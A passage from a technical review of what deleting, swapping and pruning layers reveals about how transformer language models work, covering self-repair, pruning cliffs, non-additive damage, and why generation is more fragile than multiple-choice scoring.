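| Residual sharpening | Removing unlikely candidates | Severe damage at the last layer in some models, and more confident predictions when late layers run twice | Suppression neurons multiply, and feed-forward updates grow |

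They present these stages as a hypothesis. They say that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages may occur within one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The labels also vary between versions of the paper. The abstract of the NeurIPS 2025 conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, calls the last stage "residual calibration".

The deletions and swaps mostly just distinguish the two ends of the model from the middle. They only partly support the first stage, which is supposed to span several early layers, because only deleting the first layer is catastrophic. The evidence for a longer stage comes from attention. In early layers, attention goes disproportionately to the tokens just before the current one, and this bias weakens with depth. Lad and colleagues also identified attention heads (units that work side by side within a layer's attention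 part) that collect the pieces of a word at its last token, such as one in an early layer of Pythia 2.8B.

Only the boundary between the second and third stages, at around the midpoint, resembles a transition from input to output. Deleting layers on either side of it does little harm. The evidence for this boundary comes mainly from three measurements on unaltered models.

The first uses probes, small classifiers trained on hidden states to test what information those states contain. The probes had to decide whether a word such as "bank" has the same meaning in two sentences. Their accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. But the trend is weak, because the peaks were only a little above 60 percent in a task with two possible answers. A fall in accuracy also does not show that the model has started to predict.

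The second measurement uses the logit lens. The entropy of its provisional predictions and their KL divergence from the final prediction both stay high through the first half of the layers, then decline steadily. The logit lens is unreliable in the middle of a model, which weakens this evidence. As the GPT-Neo example showed, it can miss predictions that a hidden state already contains in a different format.

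The third counts prediction neurons and suppression neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward part has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activity. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows how the neuron changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. A prediction neuron strongly raises the scores of a few tokens and barely affects the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers a few. In all 16 models, prediction neurons start to appear around the midpoint. Their share of a layer's neurons peaks at about 85 percent of the model's depth, after which suppression neurons become more common.

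The neuron count and the logit lens agree well, but they are not independent, since both rely on the unembedding matrix. If a neuron in the first half of the model promoted the right token in some earlier format, it would not count as a prediction neuron, and the logit lens would not detect its contribution. Both methods might therefore place the start of prediction at the depth where the residual stream takes on the output format, even if the prediction began to form earlier.

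Taken at face value, the measurements also fit a diffuse change better than a single transition layer or even a short band of layers. In the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, a rise from the midpoint to 85 percent of the depth extends from about layer 24 to layer 41. Lad and colleagues chose the word "ensembling" because many neurons seem to contribute jointly. They trained probes on 32 neurons of GPT-2 XL to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", and combinations of neurons did better than any single one.

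Swapping neighboring layers does reveal a change near the midpoint. Lad and colleagues did this in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL, then compared what each moved part added to the stream with its usual output and with the usual output of the part it replaced. In roughly the first half of the model, a moved feed-forward part's output was more like that of the part it replaced than its own usual output, so its position in the stack mattered more than its weights. This similarity dropped sharply about halfway through, and later feed-forward parts produced much the same output even when moved. In the second half, attention heads became more alike in GPT-2 XL but less alike in Pythia 1.4B.

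This is better evidence for a midpoint shift than the logit lens, because it does not depend on the vocabulary. However, it comes from two models, and it describes a change in how layers behave from the midpoint onward without identifying any layer that converts the representation. The later feed-forward parts are specialized, but this does not make the model much more fragile, since most swaps in the second half still do little damage.

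### Self-repair

Deleting a layer might also do little damage because later parts of the model compensate for the loss (self-repair). The damage would then understate what the layer normally does, and self-repair could in principle hide a transition layer.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured how later layers respond when part of a model is disabled. They used a 32-layer model with 7 billion parameters from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family and gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about which sport someone plays. They disabled one attention or feed-forward part at a time by replacing its output with its output on an unrelated prompt. They then compared the part's direct and total effects. The direct effect is what the part itself adds to the score of the model's top token when everything else stays fixed. The total effect is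 how much that score changes when the part is disabled and the later layers can respond.

If later layers used the disabled part, disabling it would disrupt them too, so the total effect should be larger than the direct effect. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller. McGrath and colleagues traced the difference to two responses. In their examples, a later attention part contributed more than usual. When they disabled the attention part of layer 18, the one in layer 20 promoted the same token more strongly. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Late feed-forward parts, which normally lower the score of the top token, also responded. They lowered that score less when the stream contained less support for the token.

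In the middle layers, where both responses were strongest, they restored about 70 percent of the lost score. The size of a part's direct effect best predicted the later layers' response at layer 23, where it explained 92 percent of the variation. The repair was partial on average at every layer past layer 13. In the early layers, direct effect and response had no clear relation, because those layers add almost nothing directly to the top token's score, even though disabling them does a lot of harm.

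Repair of this size would shrink the peak at a transition layer but probably not remove it. If layer k did ten times as much as each of its neighbors, and the model made up for 70 percent of the loss in every case, deleting layer k would still do ten times as much damage as deleting a neighbor. The peak would disappear only if repair were much more complete at layer k than elsewhere. That remains possible because the 70 percent figure covers only direct effects on one token's score, and a transition layer might act mostly indirectly, by putting the stream into a form that later layers depend on.

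Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in single attention heads and on ordinary text, including a million tokens of the Pile for some models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the correct token's score − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the score and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair appeared in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very uneven. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's original contribution on another, so the model did better without the head. A fixed correction factor therefore cannot convert the damage from a deletion into a measure of what the deleted part did.

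Some of the repair comes from normalization alone. Before the unembedding step, the model divides the hidden state by a number S that is proportional to its length. Disabling a head usually shortens the hidden state, so the divisor falls to S′ and all the remaining contributions grow. For a head with no other parts after it, the change in the score is

(S/S′ − 1) · original score + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

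With an original score of 15, a direct effect of 0.5 and a ratio S/S′ of only 1.02, this gives 0.3 − 0.51 = −0.21, so the rescaling hides more than half of the drop. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalization makes up for 30 percent of a head's direct effect. This compensation was strongest when they set a head's output to zero, which is how Lad and colleagues delete layers. But the final rescaling applies to the scores of all tokens alike, so it barely affects which token comes first. It therefore cannot explain why the model's top choice stays the same after a deletion, though it can make the loss and the KL divergence look better.

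### Backups and counterweights

The other two responses affect what a deletion shows in different ways. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a token's score. In one model, a later part acts as a backup, adding nothing when the layer is present and 0.7 when it is missing, so deleting the layer lowers the score from 1 to 0.7. In another model, the later part acts as a counterweight, subtracting 0.7 when the layer is present and nothing when it is missing, so deletion lowers the score from 0.3 to 0. The score drops by 0.3 in both models. This drop greatly understates the layer's work in the first model, where the layer supplied the whole score, but accurately measures the layer's net contribution in the second.

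Rushing and Nanda found individual neurons of the second kind, and the late feed-forward parts in the Chinchilla model behave in the same way. More recently, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that apparent self-repair is generally the release of a counterweight. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge statements true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried slightly more than half of the judgment. They then varied the signal from these neurons in steps, where λ = 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the opposite signal. A backup that switches on should stay level until the signal has weakened enough and then rise. A counterweight should follow a straight line,

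E(λ) = own + γλ,

where E is the later component's contribution to the judgment, "own" is the part that does not depend on the signal, and γ is negative for a counterweight.

Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, with 52 acting as counterweights and 16 reinforcing the signal. Lines fitted at three signal strengths also predicted the contributions at two others fairly well. Normalization accounted for at most 4.5 percent of the response. This is much less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments, perhaps because altering one or two neurons hardly changes the length of the hidden state. The evidence is good for this task, but the proportions may not hold for language models in general, because Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights favor or suppress words for truth and falsehood.

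*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) disabled ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M one after another and found that backup heads contributed more with each loss, while heads that normally suppress copied tokens did so less. By the tenth head, almost no suppression was left to remove. This kind of repair therefore has a limit, which may be one reason why a model can lose one layer easily but not many.

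Most of these studies disabled heads, neurons or halves of layers, so their percentages do not apply directly to deleting whole layers. Patrawala and colleagues came closer to whole-layer deletion by removing a layer's entire update from the input to the next layer. The next layer then often stopped opposing that update and partly replaced it instead, most clearly in the earlier layers. The researchers warn that this removal puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use.

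*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) skipped, repeated and swapped layers in models that make predictions from tables of data instead of text, and read off a provisional prediction after each layer. Performance often fell right after the altered layer and recovered over the following layers, except in the early layers of one model, TabPFN(2.5), where it usually did not recover.

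## Removing blocks of deep layers

Removing several layers at once can reveal where one layer compensates for the loss of another, which is hard to see when deleting a single layer. Most experiments of this kind come from work on pruning, which is meant to make models smaller and faster, and they usually remove a run of neighboring layers from the deeper half of the model.

### Choosing a block and healing the cut

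Gromov and colleagues pruned seven open models with 2.7 to 70 billion parameters. They first fixed n, the number of layers to remove. For every block of n neighboring layers, they then measured the angle between the hidden state that enters the block and the one that leaves it:

d = (1/π) · arccos( x(l) · x(l+n) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+n)‖) ),

where x(l) enters the block's lowest layer and x(l+n) enters the layer just above the block. The distance d is 0 if the block leaves the vector's direction unchanged and 0.5 if it turns the vector by a right angle. They measured it at the last token of each text, the only token whose hidden state can draw on the whole text, and averaged over 10,000 texts. Then they removed the block with the smallest distance and passed its input straight to the layer above.

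In the last stage, called healing, Gromov and colleagues trained each shortened model for 5,000 steps on C4, a public collection of web text. This used 164 million tokens for models of up to 7 billion parameters and 328 million for larger ones. They kept the original weights frozen and trained only small added matrices in the feed-forward parts.

Gromov and colleagues also tried a cruder method, which removes the deepest n layers except the last one. Without healing, it did badly even for small n. After healing, it nearly matched the first method on Llama 2 70B. They conclude that healing mainly repairs the mismatch at the cut rather than adding new knowledge.

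### Block Influence

Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, score each layer separately. A layer's Block Influence is

BI(l) = 1 − average of [ x(l) · x(l+1) / (‖x(l)‖ ‖x(l+1)‖) ],

where the average runs over all tokens of a set of sample texts. This is one minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and its output. They remove the layers with the lowest scores, without retraining.

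Two blocks can have the same Block Influence in every layer but different angular distances. Suppose that each of eight neighboring layers turns the hidden state by 10 degrees, so each has a Block Influence of only 0.015. If they all turn it the same way, the block turns it by 80 degrees, an angular distance of 0.44. If each turn is at right angles to the earlier ones, the block turns it by only about 28 degrees, a distance of 0.15.

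In the models that Men and colleagues pruned, the two measures identify the same region. The layers removed using Block Influence formed one unbroken block in all four models, although the method does not require them to be adjacent. Counting from 0, the block was layers 21 to 29 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and layers 26 to 35 of 40 in Llama 2 13B. Gromov and colleagues found the smallest angles in the deeper layers of most models, though the Qwen models also had small angles across some early blocks. Angles are smaller in deeper layers partly because the residual stream grows with depth, so an update of a given size changes its direction less.

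The last layer is an exception. Blocks that include it have some of the largest angular distances, and removing it from Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. (Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so lower is better.) Removing only its feed-forward part raised perplexity to 12.35, and removing only its attention part raised it to 7.65. Men and colleagues suggest that the last feed-forward part extends the model's output step. If so, the last layer would be indispensable without being the transition layer. The first layer similarly seems to extend the embedding.

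### The cliff

Both groups tested their pruned models on MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, where guessing gives 25 percent. When Men and colleagues removed nine layers from Llama 2 7B, its score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0 percent. Removing ten layers from Llama 2 13B lowered its score from 55.0 to 54.7 percent, although the paper's introduction gives the second figure as 52.2. Over 13 benchmarks, the 7B model kept 86 percent of its average score and the 13B model kept 92 percent.

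Gromov and colleagues removed larger and larger blocks of deep layers until the models failed. MMLU accuracy stayed nearly flat, then fell abruptly to chance. The drop came much earlier in some models than in others.

| Model | Layers | Share removed when MMLU falls to chance | Number of layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | 45 to 55% | About 14 to 18, 18 to 22 and 36 to 44 |
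| Mistral 7B | 32 | 35% | About 11 |
| Phi-2 | 32 | 25% | About 8 |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | 20% | About 6 and 8 |

Healing raised accuracy a little and slightly increased the number of layers that could be removed before accuracy collapsed. It affected next-token loss much more. With healing, the loss rose slowly and roughly linearly through the range where accuracy collapsed. In Llama 2 70B, this slow rise continued until at least 80 percent of the layers had been removed.

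### A number of layers is not a depth

The plot shows how performance changes with the number of layers removed, not where those layers were, so the sharp drop is not evidence of a transition layer. Men and colleagues also saw MMLU scores drop sharply as they removed more layers, and they inferred that the network contains certain critical layers, but their plot has the same limitation.

Suppose an experiment removes layers from an 80-layer model one at a time, deepest first but always keeping the last, and the model fails at the 40th removal, which takes out layer 40 (counting from 1). The model may fail because layer 40 is the transition layer, or because it needs about 40 layers of any kind. Both explanations predict the same curve, because each removal raises the number of missing layers by one and moves the cut one layer earlier. Telling them apart requires removing layer 40 alone, or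 removing the same number of layers at different depths.

Removing single layers from Llama 2 7B gives evidence against a fixed transition layer in that model. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) removed layers one at a time. For 21 of the 31 layers they tested, perplexity rose by less than 0.5 from a baseline of 5.47. Only removing the first or second layer was catastrophic.

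Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, compared several ways of choosing three layers to remove from Llama 3.1 8B. The intact model has 32 layers and a perplexity of 8.31 in this test.

| Layers removed, counting from 0 | How Garcia chose them | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 11, 25 | Step-by-step search for the lowest perplexity | 28.3% |
| 9, 10, 11 | Layers whose weights can replace a neighbor's | 39.1% |
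| 24, 25, 26 | Layers that can swap places with a neighbor | 40.3% |
| 14, 19, 22 | At random | 40.4% |
| 2, 3, 5 | Lowest Block Influence | 489.5% |

Removing three layers about a third of the way up, three about three quarters of the way up, or three scattered between them did almost the same damage. Only removing the early layers did much more. A diffuse change would produce this pattern, but five sets of three layers cannot rule out a special layer that none of them contains. The last row also shows that Block Influence does not always favor deep layers.

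*LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (2024) removes each run of 16 neighboring layers from Llama 3.1 8B in turn and plots the resulting accuracy against the run's depth. The number of layers removed is constant, but the experiment cannot isolate a middle layer because every run except the topmost contains layer 16, counting from 1.

How many layers a model can lose before its performance collapses depends partly on which layers are removed. In *LLM Compression by Block Removal with Constrained Binary Optimization*, Jansen, Rausch and colleagues (2026) removed half of Llama 3.3 70B and scored almost 23 points higher on MMLU than earlier methods by choosing a better set of layers to remove. *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (2026) suggests that performance collapses when too few layers remain for the model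 to complete its shift toward a decision, which depends on both the number of layers removed and their depth.

### How the measure creates or hides the cliff

Accuracy can fall suddenly even when a model gets worse at a steady rate. Suppose that the right answer to a four-option question starts with a score 2 points above each of the wrong ones, and that each removed layer reduces this lead by 0.2. With a lead of g, the softmax gives the right answer the probability

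p = e^g / (e^g + 3).

| Layers removed | Lead g | Probability of the right answer | Loss | Top choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.71 | 0.34 | Right |
| 9 | 0.2 | 0.29 | 1.24 | Right |
| 11 | −0.2 | 0.21 | 1.54 | Wrong |

The loss rises steadily and nothing special happens at the tenth layer, but the model goes from right to wrong between the ninth and eleventh removals. If the right answer has a similar lead on many questions, accuracy over the whole exam drops within a narrow range of removals. A real model ends up near 25 percent instead of 0 because its damaged scores are more like guesses than consistent errors.

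This cannot be the whole explanation. Before healing, Gromov and colleagues saw the next-token loss rise fairly sharply to the level of random guessing at about the same point where accuracy collapsed, so the unhealed models broke down there by both measures. Healing removed the jump in loss but not the drop in accuracy, and Gromov and colleagues leave open why. One possibility is that C4 text contains many tokens that are easy to predict from the words just before them. A short training run could restore those predictions, and so undo most of the rise in average loss, without restoring whatever the model needs to answer exam questions.

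Healing can also improve one measure while worsening the other. With the same layers removed from Mistral 7B, training larger added matrices improved the loss on C4 but reduced MMLU accuracy. Gromov and colleagues suspect overfitting to C4. For models that healing harmed, they chose the matrix size that gave the best MMLU score, so the healed curves partly reflect this choice.

Removing layers can also damage a model without lowering its accuracy on a benchmark. Men and colleagues removed nine layers from a version of Llama 2 7B with compressed weights. Its MMLU score barely changed, from 43.2 to 43.4 percent, but its perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8. On grade-school math, by contrast, Llama 2 70B got worse as soon as Gromov and colleagues removed any layers.

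### When damages do not add up

If each layer did its own separate share of the work, the damage from removing several would be the sum of their individual damages. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, define the damage from removing a set of layers S as

Δ(S) = loss without S − loss of the intact model,

and note that for two sets with no layer in common, Δ(S₁ ∪ S₂) generally differs from Δ(S₁) + Δ(S₂). This is non-additivity.

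Garcia gives a small example from the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium. Removing layer 5 raises perplexity by 5.1 percent, layer 13 by 6.5 percent and layer 15 by 5.4 percent. If the increases in loss simply added, removing all three layers would raise perplexity by about 18 percent, because perplexities multiply when losses add. The actual increase was 22.3 percent.

Removing more of a model can also do less damage. Sieberling, Kuznedelev and colleagues (2024), in *EvoPress*, compared two pruned versions of Llama 3 8B. The second lacked all the parts removed from the first, plus others, yet its perplexity was 24.4, compared with 188.0 for the first and 5.5 for the intact model. A large drop in performance after a removal therefore does not prove that the model needed the missing computation, because the drop may come from a mismatch between the parts on either side of the gap.

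For a systematic picture, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove*, grouped the layers of four models into pairs and tested every possible set of up to six pairs (up to four in the largest model). With and without a repair step, this came to about 53,000 pruned models. If c is the increase in loss, the interaction between groups i and j is

μ(i, j) = c(i and j together) − c(i) − c(j).

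Each model had three to five critical groups, usually the first ones, and removing any one of them more than doubled perplexity. Their interactions were strongly negative, since a model that has already failed cannot get much worse. Among all other groups, the average interaction was positive. It was strongest for close neighbors and faded to near zero for groups more than about ten layers apart.

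Positive interactions between neighbors are what one would expect if nearby layers back each other up. But they can also arise without any backup. Su and colleagues show that a small disturbance δ of the residual stream moves the output by a KL divergence of about

½ δᵀFδ,

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the output is to each direction. If removing one layer causes the disturbance δ₁ and removing another causes δ₂, the two together cost

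½ δ₁ᵀFδ₁ + ½ δ₂ᵀFδ₂ + δ₁ᵀFδ₂.

The last term is the interaction, which is positive whenever both disturbances push the output in similar directions. So the interactions are consistent with a gradual change spread over neighboring layers, but they do not prove redundancy. They are also averaged over all depths, which could hide a short transition band where they are unusually strong.

Gromov and colleagues removed a single block because they expected scattered removals to work worse, with each gap creating its own mismatch. Su and colleagues found the opposite for models without repair. When they removed four or more groups, the best set always consisted of two or three separate runs, and removing the best single block gave a perplexity 18 to 588 percent higher.

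Then they repaired each gap with a linear map, fitted so that the layer before the gap produces roughly the hidden state that originally followed the removed layers. With this repair, the best set of layers to remove was a single block or a block plus one more run. For Llama 3.1 8B without 12 of its 32 layers, repair lowered the lowest possible perplexity from 84.2 to 35.1, compared with 13.7 for the intact model. The map can apparently replace much of what a run of neighboring layers does jointly. Healing by fine-tuning is a different procedure, but it could shift the best choice in the same way.

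### Redundant for what?

Any method for choosing which layers to remove needs a measure of damage and some text to compute it on. Kim and colleagues call this combination the calibration configuration, and they tested whether it matters more than the search method. They removed seven or nine layers from three models of about 8 billion parameters, using seven search methods that ranged from ranking the layers once to evolutionary search. One configuration measured damage by perplexity on C4, and the other by how strongly the model favored the right answer over the wrong ones on common-sense questions.

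The searches mostly removed neighboring layers from the middle to late part of the model with the first configuration, and more scattered layers with the second. When Kim and colleagues ranked the layers of Qwen3 8B once and removed nine, average perplexity on three test sets was 32 with the first configuration and about 54,000 with the second. By comparison, changing the search method usually changed perplexity by less than a factor of ten.

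Changing the configuration shifted average accuracy on reasoning benchmarks by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method shifted it by up to 7.5. The searches did not always select the same layers. When seven searches each removed seven layers from Qwen3 8B to minimize perplexity, they selected 19 different layers in total, and no layer was on all seven lists. Kim and colleagues changed the measure and the text at the same time, so their experiment does not show which change caused the difference. They also used a single random seed.

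Whether a layer is redundant therefore depends on the measure, the set of texts and, as Su and colleagues found, the method of repair. A ranking of layers by redundancy is meaningful only when these are specified. Even then, the best set of eight layers to remove can differ from the eight layers that are best to remove individually, because the effects of removing layers don't simply add up.

Basu and colleagues show that two reasonable rankings of layers can differ widely. They removed eight layers from Llama 2 7B, once by Block Influence and once by a score that favors layers that neither amplify nor dampen small errors in the residual stream.

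| Score | Layers removed, counting from 0 | Perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | None | 5.5 | 72.3% |
| Block Influence | 21, 23 to 29 | 25.3 | 59.9% |
| Error amplification | 7, 9 to 14, 30 | 16.2 | 58.3% |

The two sets have no layer in common. Removing the first gives slightly better accuracy, while removing the second gives clearly better perplexity. Both leave layers 15 to 20 in place, but this is only weak evidence that the model needs those middle layers, because removing eight of 32 layers leaves 24 in place whatever the score.

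## Layer removal tested on generation instead of multiple choice

Pruned models can keep most of their score on MMLU, which only requires them to choose among four options. The test program usually computes the probability the model assigns to each option and takes the most probable one as the model's answer. In a generative test, the model writes the answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next.

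Multiple-choice scoring and generation can give different results even for the same questions. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (Song, Wang and colleagues, 2025) removed layers one at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and tested the models on MMLU in both formats. Only the earliest layers mattered when answers were scored by comparing the probabilities of the options, but removing middle and deep layers also caused large drops in score when the models had to write their answers.

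The gap is wider when more of the model is removed. In *Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies*, He, Sun and colleagues (2026) removed either the attention part or the feed-forward part from eight layers of Mistral 7B. One of their five generative tests was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

| Parts removed | Multiple choice, average score | Generation, average score | GSM8K |
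|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3 | 22.3 | 48.4 |
| 8 attention parts | 69.8 | 13.2 | 36.2 |
| 8 feed-forward parts | 64.3 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

### Critical layers for math and code

Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning in LLMs*, removed single layers from Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They tested the models on three generative tasks, GSM8K (solving math word problems), HumanEval+ (writing short Python functions) and XSUM (summarizing news articles). Removing some layers did little harm, including early layers in Qwen and some deeper layers in Llama. Removing others caused sharp drops in math and coding, and the depths of these layers differed between tasks and between model families, such as Qwen and Mistral. Summarization stayed largely stable, except when a removal disrupted the model's writing in general.

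In an earlier study from the same group, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) identified the layers critical for math using GSM8K and the harder MATH500. Counting from 0, the critical layer was 23 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, while Llama 3.1 8B had two, layers 15 and 18 of 32. Removing a critical layer reduced accuracy by 60 to 80 percent. On TriviaQA, where the models answer factual questions in their own words, the largest drops were only 10 to 30 percent and no layer stood out. In Qwen3 8B, Song and colleagues found large drops on GSM8K at layers 6, 23 and 35 (the final layer).

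Since TriviaQA and XSUM also require the model to write, generation alone does not explain these peaks.

### What the altered models get wrong

Removing a layer can make a model repeat itself, but repetition does not explain most of the sharp drops in performance. Shrestha and colleagues found that removing layer 2 of Qwen increased repetition and lowered performance. Mistral also became repetitive without layer 24, but its scores held up because it gave a valid answer before it started repeating itself. Removing layers near the sharp drops in Qwen and Llama left the text mostly fluent.

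Nepal and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen and asked it how many hours it takes to read 120 pages at 8 pages per 20 minutes. The model correctly worked out 0.4 pages per minute and set up the right division, 120/0.4, but gave the result as 2,400 minutes instead of 300. In code, removing the same layer caused many more unbalanced parentheses, such as an expression that opens with a square bracket and closes with a round one.

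Shrestha and colleagues separated arithmetic from text generation by using 200 problems with single-digit answers, such as (7 + 5) − 6. They checked only whether the model ranked the correct digit first among the ten. Removing layers near the middle of Llama still substantially lowered accuracy, at about the same depths as on GSM8K. Arithmetic therefore depends on those layers even when the answer is one token long.

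### How much training recovers

Shrestha and colleagues also removed about a quarter of the layers from several models and then fine-tuned them on public instruction data. The models kept 66 to 84 percent of their original scores on classification tests (mostly multiple choice), but only 14 to 33 percent on generative ones. These percentages exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a model that guessed at random would keep about 37 percent of Llama's original MMLU score but essentially none of its GSM8K score.

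Training each pruned model on answers generated by its unpruned version worked better. In the best cases, Llama kept 91 percent of its classification score and 63 percent of its generative score. Shrestha and colleagues then trained all the weights of three pruned models on GSM8K problems.

| Model | Layers removed | GSM8K before training | After training | Intact model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 | 0.9% | 51.5% | 79.3% |
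| Qwen2.5 7B | 7 | 2.1% | 65.2% | 89.4% |

With eight layers removed, Mistral reached only 11.3 percent after this training, compared with 46.1 percent for the intact model. Llama had reached 60.1 percent on GSM8K after lighter training on more varied prompts, so it can recover to a score above 51.5 percent.

Much longer training also did not fully restore performance. Shrestha and colleagues tested a public version of Llama 3.1 8B with half its layers removed, which had then been trained on about 94 billion tokens to imitate the original. Even after further fine-tuning, it scored 23.9 percent on GSM8K, about half the original's score. The model's developers report stronger results after additional training on math, code and instructions.

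### Recognizing an answer without producing it

A model that fails to write the right answer may still be able to pick it from a list. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, tested this on individual questions. They pruned by setting half of the weights to zero instead of removing layers, so their results apply to layer removal only by analogy. Their main test was TyDiQA, in which the model answers questions about short passages in several languages.

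They started with the questions that the intact model answered correctly in both formats. The dissociation rate is the share of these that the pruned model still gets right as multiple choice but no longer in its own words:

dissociation rate = (right in both before, only in multiple choice after) / (right in both before).

| Model | Questions | Dissociation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | TyDiQA | 28.1% |
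| Qwen3 8B | XQuAD (a second multilingual set) | 31.9% |
| Mistral 7B | TyDiQA | 38.7% |
| Phi-3-mini | TyDiQA | 49.6% |

All four rates are for models with half of their weights pruned. The prompts differed between models, so the table is not a reliable ranking. The rate also varied widely by language. For Qwen3 8B, it was 12 percent in English, 39 percent in Swahili and 50 percent in Bengali.

Lucky guesses cannot explain these rates, because few questions were answered wrongly in both formats. A model that had lost the answer would guess the right option about a quarter of the time, so it would get about three questions wrong in both formats for every one it guessed correctly.

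After pruning, the right answer usually no longer ranked first but was still near the top. Among the questions that the pruned model could answer only as multiple choice, the median rank of the right answer's first token was 3.5, in a vocabulary of 151,936. Across all questions in a smaller sample, pruning lowered the accuracy of the model's top answer from 46.9 to 37.8 percent, but the share of questions with at least one right answer in ten random attempts barely changed, from 57.0 to 56.3 percent. Some of the failures were also fairly mild. For example, Wen and colleagues marked the pruned model wrong for writing that the Azores were discovered in "the 15th century" instead of "Around 1427". In smaller Qwen3 models, pruning damaged recognition at least as much as generation.

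Removing many layers does more than lower the rank of the right answer. Song and Zheng (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling*, removed half the layers of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and GLM-4.7-Flash, then allowed up to 2,048 attempts at each math problem and 512 at each coding problem. The share of problems solved at least once still fell to 9.4 and 5.4 percent of the intact models' share. Because half the layers were removed, this result does not show whether removing one critical layer erases an ability or only lowers the rank of the right answer.

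### Why generation is more fragile

In open generation, the right token has to score higher than every other token in the vocabulary. Suppose its score is 2 points above the best of the three wrong options in a multiple-choice question, but only 0.3 points above the next-highest token in the vocabulary. If removing a layer shrinks both leads by 0.5, the model still chooses the right option but writes the wrong token.

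He and colleagues give a formula for how far a small disturbance shifts the whole distribution. If removing part of a model changes the score of token v by Δz(v), then at the standard sampling setting

KL(p‖q) ≈ ½ Var(Δz),

where the variance weights each token by its original probability p(v). Likely tokens therefore count most, and unlikely ones hardly count. In their multiple-choice prompts, the option letters usually had low probabilities and often kept their order after pruning. The distribution can therefore change a great deal without changing the multiple-choice answer.

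Errors also accumulate during generation. At the first token, the intact and pruned models receive the same prompt. After that, each also receives its own output, so their inputs diverge. He et al. compared Qwen2.5 7B to a version missing eight attention sublayers and found that their outputs were much more similar at the first token than at later ones.

A simple calculation shows how much the length of an answer matters. Suppose an answer is right only if every step is right, steps fail independently, and removing a layer lowers each step's reliability from 99.9 to 99.7 percent.

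| Steps in the answer | Intact model is right | Altered model is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 50 | 95% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 5% |

A removal that has no visible effect on a one-step test can therefore be disastrous on a very long one. Steps in real tasks are not independent, and models sometimes correct their own mistakes, but long tasks do seem to make more layers look critical. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2025) removed each layer in turn from s1.1-7B, a model trained to reason at length, and tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 competition math problems. Removing almost any single layer hurt performance, often substantially.

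Removing layers also made endless repetition more common. Qwen3 8B got stuck in loops in 10 percent of its answers when intact, 40 percent with one layer removed, and 100 percent with two removed. Fine-tuning nearly eliminated the loops, but accuracy remained well below the original level.

### One crossing point or several specialized steps

The critical layers for math look more like specialized steps than a transition from input to output. A model has to make that transition for every token it writes, so removing the transition layer should damage calculations, summaries and trivia answers alike. But Qwen2.5 7B without layer 23 still writes fluent explanations and answers most of the trivia questions it could answer before.

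Removing a layer sometimes helps. *TELL-TALE* (Naim, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama 3.1 8B did better on hard GSM8K problems without layer 3, while removing early layers reduced its accuracy on common-sense questions to nearly zero. The best single removal raised its score on the hard problems from 39 to 59 percent. Part of this gain may come from better-formatted answers. The model scored 79 percent on the full GSM8K in Shrestha and colleagues' tests, so 39 percent is low even for harder problems.

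The transition layer hypothesis requires only that the boundary be fixed within each model, so the different locations in Qwen and Llama do not count against it. Nepal and colleagues also found that the critical layers stayed the same after instruction tuning, imitation of a stronger model, and reinforcement learning, so their positions seem to be set during the original training. But a fixed boundary does not explain why the same model has a critical layer for math and none for trivia, or why Llama has two critical layers.

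Nepal and colleagues did find a change in the hidden states near the critical layers. They grouped the tokens of a long prompt by the similarity of their hidden states, once after the first layer and again after each later layer, and compared the groupings with normalized mutual information:

NMI(C, D) = I(C, D) / ((H(C) + H(D)) / 2),

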